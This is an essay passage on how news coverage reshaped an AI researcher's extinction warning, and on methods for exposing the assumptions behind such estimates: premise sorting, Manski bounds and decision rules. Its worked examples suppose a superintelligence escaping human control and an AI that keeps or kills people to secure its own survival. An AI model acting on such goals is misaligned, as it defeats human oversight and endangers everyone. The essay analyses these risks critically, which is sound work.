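When news outlets repeat a warning, it can also end up among records of actual harm. The OECD's monitor, which collects AI incidents and hazards from the news, has a separate entry for the resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), with a summary written by AI. Anyone who counts such entries to find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous has to separate events from opinions about future events.

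### Coverage that made the claims milder

Some reporters softened the same posts. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026) wrote that Coxon warned that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life". Fortune (2026) carried the same wording the next day. Coxon's own words were "the people building AI" and "kill us all". "Threaten human life" is much weaker, since it could also describe a faulty car. "Some" may describe the industry more accurately than Coxon did, because plenty of people who build AI don't share the fear, but a reporter who thinks so should quote him and then correct him.

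Several outlets also weakened Hubinger's estimate, probably without noticing. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put those words in quotation marks, although Hubinger never wrote that sentence. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and then put "it" at over 10%. In context, he almost certainly meant the chance that AI *will* kill everyone. Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* is a smaller claim, because an AI might be able to kill everyone and never do it. Gulf Daily News and Forlini used similar wording.

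Axios both overstated and understated the warnings in a single article. It reported that three researchers had warned of human destruction this decade, then reassured readers that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat". Marks, whom the article quotes, had written that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He didn't say it was likely, but most people would call a danger that might arrive that soon imminent.

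In another article, Axios tried to explain why such numbers sound worse outside the industry. It suggested that a 10% p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" at an AI company, while passengers would refuse to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The distinction is useful, but it can make the number sound harmless, even though enormous uncertainty about whether a plane will crash is also a reason not to board it.

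Some outlets dropped a qualification even from Hubinger's reassurance. Fox Business, Gulf Daily News and PinkNews all reported his view that present models carry a low risk, but only PinkNews added that Anthropic had said in its August safety report that it was "less confident" than before in some of the assessments it had described as low risk.

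## How a reader can find the assumptions behind an estimate

Most people who heard about Hubinger's estimate got a bare claim: there is an over 10% chance of extinction from AI within ten years. Nobody can recover his reasoning from a post on X, but a reader can work out what anyone would have to believe for the claim to be true. There are five steps:

1. Fix the event, the deadline and the conditions.
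2. List the premises, including the ones nobody stated.
3. Sort them into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.
4. Change one premise at a time and see how far the answer moves.
5. Ask what evidence could refute each premise, and when it could arrive.

### Fixing the claim and finding its premises

Extinction means that everyone dies. A collapse that leaves a million survivors doesn't count, though many people would include it in their p(doom). Ten years from September 2026 is September 2036, so everyone has to be dead by then. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, it has about a year to kill eight billion people, so the estimate depends on how quickly it could do that as well as on when it arrives.

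The conditions are harder to settle, because the estimate might be for a world where governments do nothing, or it might already account for government action. The worked example below treats it as covering everything that could happen, including government action. Someone who believes the risk is 11% and someone who believes it is 90% could also both say "over 10%". It makes sense to test a figure just above 10%, since anyone who believes a higher figure also believes the risk is at least that high.

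A reader can find an unstated premise by imagining that the stated premises are true but the conclusion is false. For example, someone might argue that humanity will be extinct by 2036 because a company will build a superintelligence in 2030 and lose control of it. Even if that happens, people could still be alive in 2036 because the AI gains nothing by killing them, it still needs them to run its chip factories, several AI systems hold one another in check, or the AI's plan takes fifteen years. The argument needs a premise that makes each of these possibilities unlikely.

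The test also works on reassuring claims. Andreessen's argument that AI can't want to kill anyone, for example, relies on the unstated premise that only things with wants do serious harm. A reader can't list every premise behind a forecast, but can stop when nobody in the dispute would deny the ones that remain, such as the premise that no asteroid will hit the Earth first.

### Five kinds of premise

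The sorting in the third step comes from *Why They Disagree*, the study that broke Andreessen's podcast argument into premises. The study used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI from hundreds of Lex Fridman podcast interviews. Of these conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. A typical argument had five premises. Speakers left some types of premise unstated much more often than others.

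| Type | Example from the ten-year claim | Share of such premises left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Nobody has a proven way to control a superintelligence | 9% |
| Forecast | Someone will build one by 2036 | 5% |
| Cause | Losing control of it would lead to everyone's death | 32% |
| Definition | "Superintelligence" means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work | 40% |
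| Value | A 10% risk of extinction is too high to accept | 43% |

Speakers usually state their facts and forecasts, so a reader looking for unstated assumptions should check causes, definitions and values first. The value in the last row doesn't affect whether the probability is right, and matters only when someone recommends a response.

The researchers also looked for the source of each disagreement. They paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and found that one person could not hold both conclusions in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then used the models to identify the premises that clashed and to judge whether each clash would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A clash that would remain is a root disagreement. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, clash on seven points, but four of those would disappear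 if they agreed on whether AI will improve gradually.

In arguments about existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of root disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19%, values 11% and definitions about 4%. Facts were 39% of the premises in these arguments, so the speakers disagreed over facts about half as often as they would have if every type of premise were equally open to dispute. In arguments about jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements.

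Knowing what kind of disagreement is involved helps because different kinds need different remedies. Many forecasts can be checked by waiting, and research can narrow a dispute about causes. If people disagree about a definition, they may only need to explain their terms, but a disagreement about values requires negotiation. Giving both sides of the extinction debate more facts about today's models will probably change few minds.

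The study covers one podcast with one host, whose guests include many technologists, so the percentages may not hold for campaign literature or parliamentary debates. Language models did nearly all the work. DeepSeek and Claude each extracted the arguments, and GPT-4.1 made the final decision from summaries that the models had also written. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This is reassuring about the extraction but doesn't test the later step, in which the models decided which clashes were roots. The same conclusions also appear in many pairs, so the 9,182 pairs provide much less independent evidence than 9,182 unrelated pairs would.

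The 76% needs particular care because the models found implicit premises by treating each speaker as coherent and adding whatever the argument needed. If a speaker jumped to a conclusion, the models may have filled the gap with a premise the speaker never had in mind. The figure therefore measures how often an argument needs something its author didn't say, which is what a reader needs to know to check the argument.

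Some disagreements don't fit the five types. The study traces the dispute between Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky to two roots, one of which is whether arguments for extinction have any testable content. The models labeled this root a dispute about facts, but the researchers acknowledge that it is partly about what kind of claim people should accept as evidence, and that their scheme has no separate category for this. Claims about who bears the burden of proof are hard to classify for the same reason. It is probably best to list those separately, since they can decide the conclusion without describing the world.

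### Adding one assumption at a time

Manski's layered analysis is a systematic way to carry out the fourth step. The analyst first reports what the data show without any assumptions, then adds assumptions one by one, starting with the most credible. His example is a 1998 study he wrote with Daniel Nagin on young offenders in Utah, in which two assumptions about judges led to opposite policy conclusions.

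Criminologists had long argued about whether to confine juvenile offenders. Some thought confinement made treatment possible. Others thought it taught young people to see themselves as criminals and surrounded them with peers who did the same. A randomized experiment could have tested this, but these are difficult to run in criminal justice. *Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok, 2008), a set of lecture notes on the study, reports that the Utah records covered 13,197 juveniles from the early 1970s. Judges had confined 11% of them. Within two years, 77% of the confined offenders had reoffended, compared with 59% of the others.

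It is tempting to conclude that confinement raised reoffending by 18 percentage points, but that assumes judges sentenced at random. Without any assumption, the calculation goes like this:

- If judges had confined everyone, the 11% they did confine would still have contributed 8.5 points to the reoffending rate (0.11 × 77%). The other 89% might all have reoffended or might all have stayed out of trouble, so the rate could have been anywhere from 8.5% to 97.5%.
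- If judges had confined no one, the 89% would have contributed 52.5 points (0.89 × 59%), and the remaining 11% could have added anything from 0 to 11. The rate would have been between 52.5% and 63.5%.

Confining everyone instead of no one could therefore have lowered the rate by as much as 55 points or raised it by as much as 45. (Tabarrok gives 56 and 44, and the difference is probably due to rounding.) This kind of range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so the records alone can't show whether confinement helps. Without any records, the effect could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the records do cut the range in half.

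The next table adds assumptions for the 3,072 offenders who had been referred to the juvenile justice system at least twice before.

| Assumption | Effect on reoffending of confining everyone instead of no one |
|---|---|
| None | 65 points lower to 35 higher |
| Judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending least likely | 4 lower to 13 higher |
| The same, and offenders in different districts respond alike | 2 to 6 higher |
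| Judges confine the offenders most likely to reoffend | 65 lower to 2 higher |
| The same, and offenders in different districts respond alike | 11 to 62 lower |
| Judges sentence at random | 2 higher |

If judges choose the sentence that works best for each offender, the offenders they did not confine would have done no better in confinement. Confinement can then have helped only the few confined offenders who did not reoffend, so its possible benefit is tiny. If judges instead confine the offenders most likely to reoffend, the high reoffending rate among confined offenders may only reflect the risk they already posed, and confinement could have helped a great deal.

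The assumption about districts is that offenders everywhere respond to a sentence alike, even though judges in different districts have different habits. If so, the true effect must lie within every district's range, and the overlap of those ranges is narrower than any one of them. Adding this assumption made both conclusions firmer, and they now have opposite signs. But it doesn't establish which of the two accounts of how judges behave is right, so settling the policy question would require studying the judges.

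### The ten-year claim in layers

The same method works for the claim about extinction, although every input has to be a judgment. The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from any expert or study. The example assumes that extinction comes only through an uncontrolled superintelligence.

| Premise added | Illustrative probability | Chance of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence in time | 20–80% | 0–80% |
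| People lose control of it, if someone builds it | 10–70% | 0–56% |
| It kills everyone before the deadline, if both of these happen | 5–90% | about 0.1–50% |

As in Carlsmith's model, each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, so a reader can multiply them. The upper end of the second row is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The lower end is zero in every row before the last, because an uncontrolled superintelligence might never kill anyone. The last row ranges from 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%, to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%.

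The first two premises can only rule out high estimates. Someone who argues only that superintelligence is close and hard to control has given no reason to think that the risk is above zero. Most of the support for a positive number has to come from the last premise, which has the least evidence.

The assumption that there is only one route to extinction also matters. If people could use weaker AI to make a virus that kills everyone, and this added at most two percentage points, the range would become roughly 0.1% to 52%. The top of the range would hardly change, but for a reader who favors numbers near the bottom, such a virus could account for most of the risk.

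A reader can find which premise affects the answer most by starting from middling values of 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 10%, and varying one at a time. Moving the first premise from 20% to 80% takes the answer from 4% to 16%. Moving the second across its range takes it from 2.5% to 17.5%, and moving the third takes it from 1% to 18%. The third matters most because the top of its range is 18 times the bottom, compared with seven times for the second and four times for the first. A reader with limited time is therefore best off examining whether an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone within the time left.

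Working backward from the estimate is often quicker. If the first two premises have probabilities of 50% and 40%, their combined probability is 20%, so a 10% chance of extinction requires a probability of at least 50% for the third. The next table shows this calculation for other values.

| Chance of superintelligence in time | Third premise needed if loss of control is 10% | If it is 40% | If it is 70% |
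|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | impossible | impossible | 71% |
| 50% | impossible | 50% | 29% |
| 80% | impossible | 31% | 18% |

Anyone who puts the chance of losing control at 10% has to reject the claim, however soon they expect superintelligence and however deadly they think it would be, because 80% of 10% is only 8%. In the opposite corner of the table, someone who gives the first two premises 80% and 70% needs only 18% for the third to accept the claim. To deny it, they would have to be fairly confident that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spare people. A reader can also use the table to question an author who gives only the total. For example, an author who says "over 10%" but gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in time must believe that it would probably escape control and then probably kill everyone.

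### What could refute each premise

The forecast that someone will build superintelligence by 2036 can be decisively refuted only in 2036, but relevant evidence will arrive earlier. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace slowed to a doubling every three years, the forecast would look much weaker. The forecast can also change with the definition of superintelligence, which evidence can't refute. A system that surpasses people only at AI research could arrive well before one that surpasses them at nearly everything.

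Evidence about loss of control comes mostly from tests of weaker models, so a reader can ask what result would count against the premise. Uuk and colleagues write that their review doesn't disconfirm the theoretical arguments, partly because the dangerous behavior may emerge only in systems more capable than any tested so far. That could well be true, but a defender of the theory could say it after any result. The premise becomes refutable if the defender says in advance how capable a model must be, and in which abilities, for its good behavior to count as evidence against it.

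Uuk and colleagues also changed their scoring rules to test whether their grades held. With stricter scoring, their grade for situational awareness fell from "weakly implausible" to "highly implausible", and with more generous scoring it could become "weakly plausible". So the direction of that finding depends on how strictly the raters judged the studies, which readers know only because the researchers checked. The researchers also point out that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favors striking results.

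The premise that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone is the hardest to test safely. Researchers could examine parts of it, such as whether machines could keep power stations and chip factories running without people. If machines clearly couldn't do this by the early 2030s, an AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to keep people alive past the deadline.

### How official reports express disagreement

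Governments need reviews that draw on many experts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known system for writing them. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. When it can also give a probability, it uses fixed phrases. "Likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

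Using two scales lets authors report low confidence in a claim without suggesting that the event is improbable, which is hard to do with a single label such as "weakly plausible". But the likelihood phrases work badly for extinction. A 12% chance of everyone dying would count as "unlikely", and a one-in-a-million chance would get the same label as a 0.9% chance. The worked example's range of 0.1% to 50% doesn't fit any of the narrower phrases, so an author following the IPCC's system would do better to print the range and add "low confidence".

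*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international review of AI risk, is clearest about assumptions when it discusses jobs. Some economists expect modest effects, while others expect large falls in wages and employment. The report explains that they disagree partly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A reader can take a view on those questions and see which forecast follows.

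Their summary is less helpful about loss of control. They write that current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas, without saying how likely experts think loss of control is or why experts disagree. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the report's caution that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely. That is accurate, but "vary widely" could describe a range from 1% to 5% or from 0.01% to 90%.

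Bengio and colleagues do several other things that campaigners and companies could copy. They list gaps in the evidence in each section. They separate risks with solid data behind them, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks whose evidence comes from laboratory work, modeling and theory. They also give four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, instead of one forecast. They considered evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. At the pace of improvement that the UN panel cites, a sentence about "current systems" goes out of date within months, so a reader needs to check its date.

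The UN panel has 40 members and must document both consensus and disagreement. Its report says that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which is candid, but readers can't tell which points some members reject. The panel also warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean almost any probability. The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). A confidence rating for each finding would make that report much easier to use.

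The two reviews are less independent than they appear. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the UN panel behind the other, and two senior advisers to the first, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are members of that panel. Agreement between the reviews is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

### How to decide when the range is wide

Both reviews describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose badly if they act early and be too late if they wait. Manski turns to decision theory but warns that it has no single answer. Suppose a government has four options, and that a catastrophe causing a loss of 100 units will either happen unless someone acts or not happen at all. All the numbers in this table are invented.

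| Option | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Require safety forms that nobody reads | 102 | 2 | 72 |
| Inspect AI companies | 40 | 2 | 10 |
| Halt development | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Decision theorists agree on one rule, which is never to choose a dominated option. An option is dominated if some other option does better in every case the government thinks possible. The unread forms cost two units and prevent nothing, so carrying on as now is better whether or not AI is dangerous. Someone whose p(doom) is 0.01% and someone whose p(doom) is 90% can agree to reject them.

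Choosing among the other three options requires a further rule, and Manski discusses three.

- **Expected utility** weights each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected loss is 100*p* for carrying on, 2 + 38*p* for inspections and 30 for a halt. Carrying on is best when *p* is below about 3%, inspections are best from there up to about 74%, and a halt is best above that.
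- **Maximin** picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses are 100, 40 and 30, so it favors a halt.
- **Minimax regret** looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. If AI is dangerous, the best choice is a halt, with a loss of 30, so a government that carried on would regret 70 units and one that relied on inspections would regret 10. If AI is not dangerous, the halt brings a regret of 30. Inspections have the smallest maximum regret, so this rule favors them.

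Each rule has a drawback. Expected utility requires a probability, and that probability is in dispute. Maximin doesn't require one, but a government using it would choose the halt even if the danger were one in a billion, as long as it considered the danger possible. Minimax regret avoids that extreme, but it also doesn't account for how likely each case is.

The choice also depends on the losses, so a reader can check them in the same way. If inspections worked less well and left a loss of 80 instead of 40, minimax regret would switch to the halt. If the loss from a halt were 3 instead of 30, perhaps because the government gives great weight to future generations, expected utility would favor a halt whenever *p* was above 3%. Such values belong in the table of losses, where other people can see and dispute them.

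### Whether such ranges are useless

Critics can object that people knew without any calculation that the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 50%. Tabarrok likewise calls the Utah range calculated without assumptions disappointing, because it doesn't show even whether the effect is positive or negative.

Manski argues that a study's conclusions should be only as strong as its evidence. Researchers who overreach damage their own credibility and public trust in science. After his committee examined the two studies of cocaine policy, it concluded "to its great frustration" that the country shouldn't draw even tentative lessons from either. Anyone can narrow a range without new evidence by adding an assumption, provided they state it. For the Utah offenders with at least two earlier referrals, the range is 100 points wide. Assuming that judges choose the most effective sentence narrows it to 17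 points, while assuming that they confine the highest-risk offenders narrows it only to 67.

A wide range can also be enough to make a decision. With the losses in the table, expected utility favors a halt only if the probability is above 74%, so people who accept the range of 0.1% to 50% can rule out a halt without agreeing on a single probability. If the loss from a halt were three units, the same range would rule out every option except carrying on and halting.

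The objection is stronger where a range includes a threshold. A range of 0.1% to 50% includes the 3% at which inspections become worthwhile, so expected utility can't be used to decide whether to carry on or inspect. The government then has to defend a stronger assumption or use a rule that needs no probability. Manski suggests that an agency that must publish one number could pick a point within its range by some convention, but here the choice of convention would affect the decision. The ordinary midpoint is about 25%, which favors inspections. The geometric midpoint, which is larger than the bottom of the range by the same factor as it is smaller than the top, is about 2.2%, which favors carrying on.
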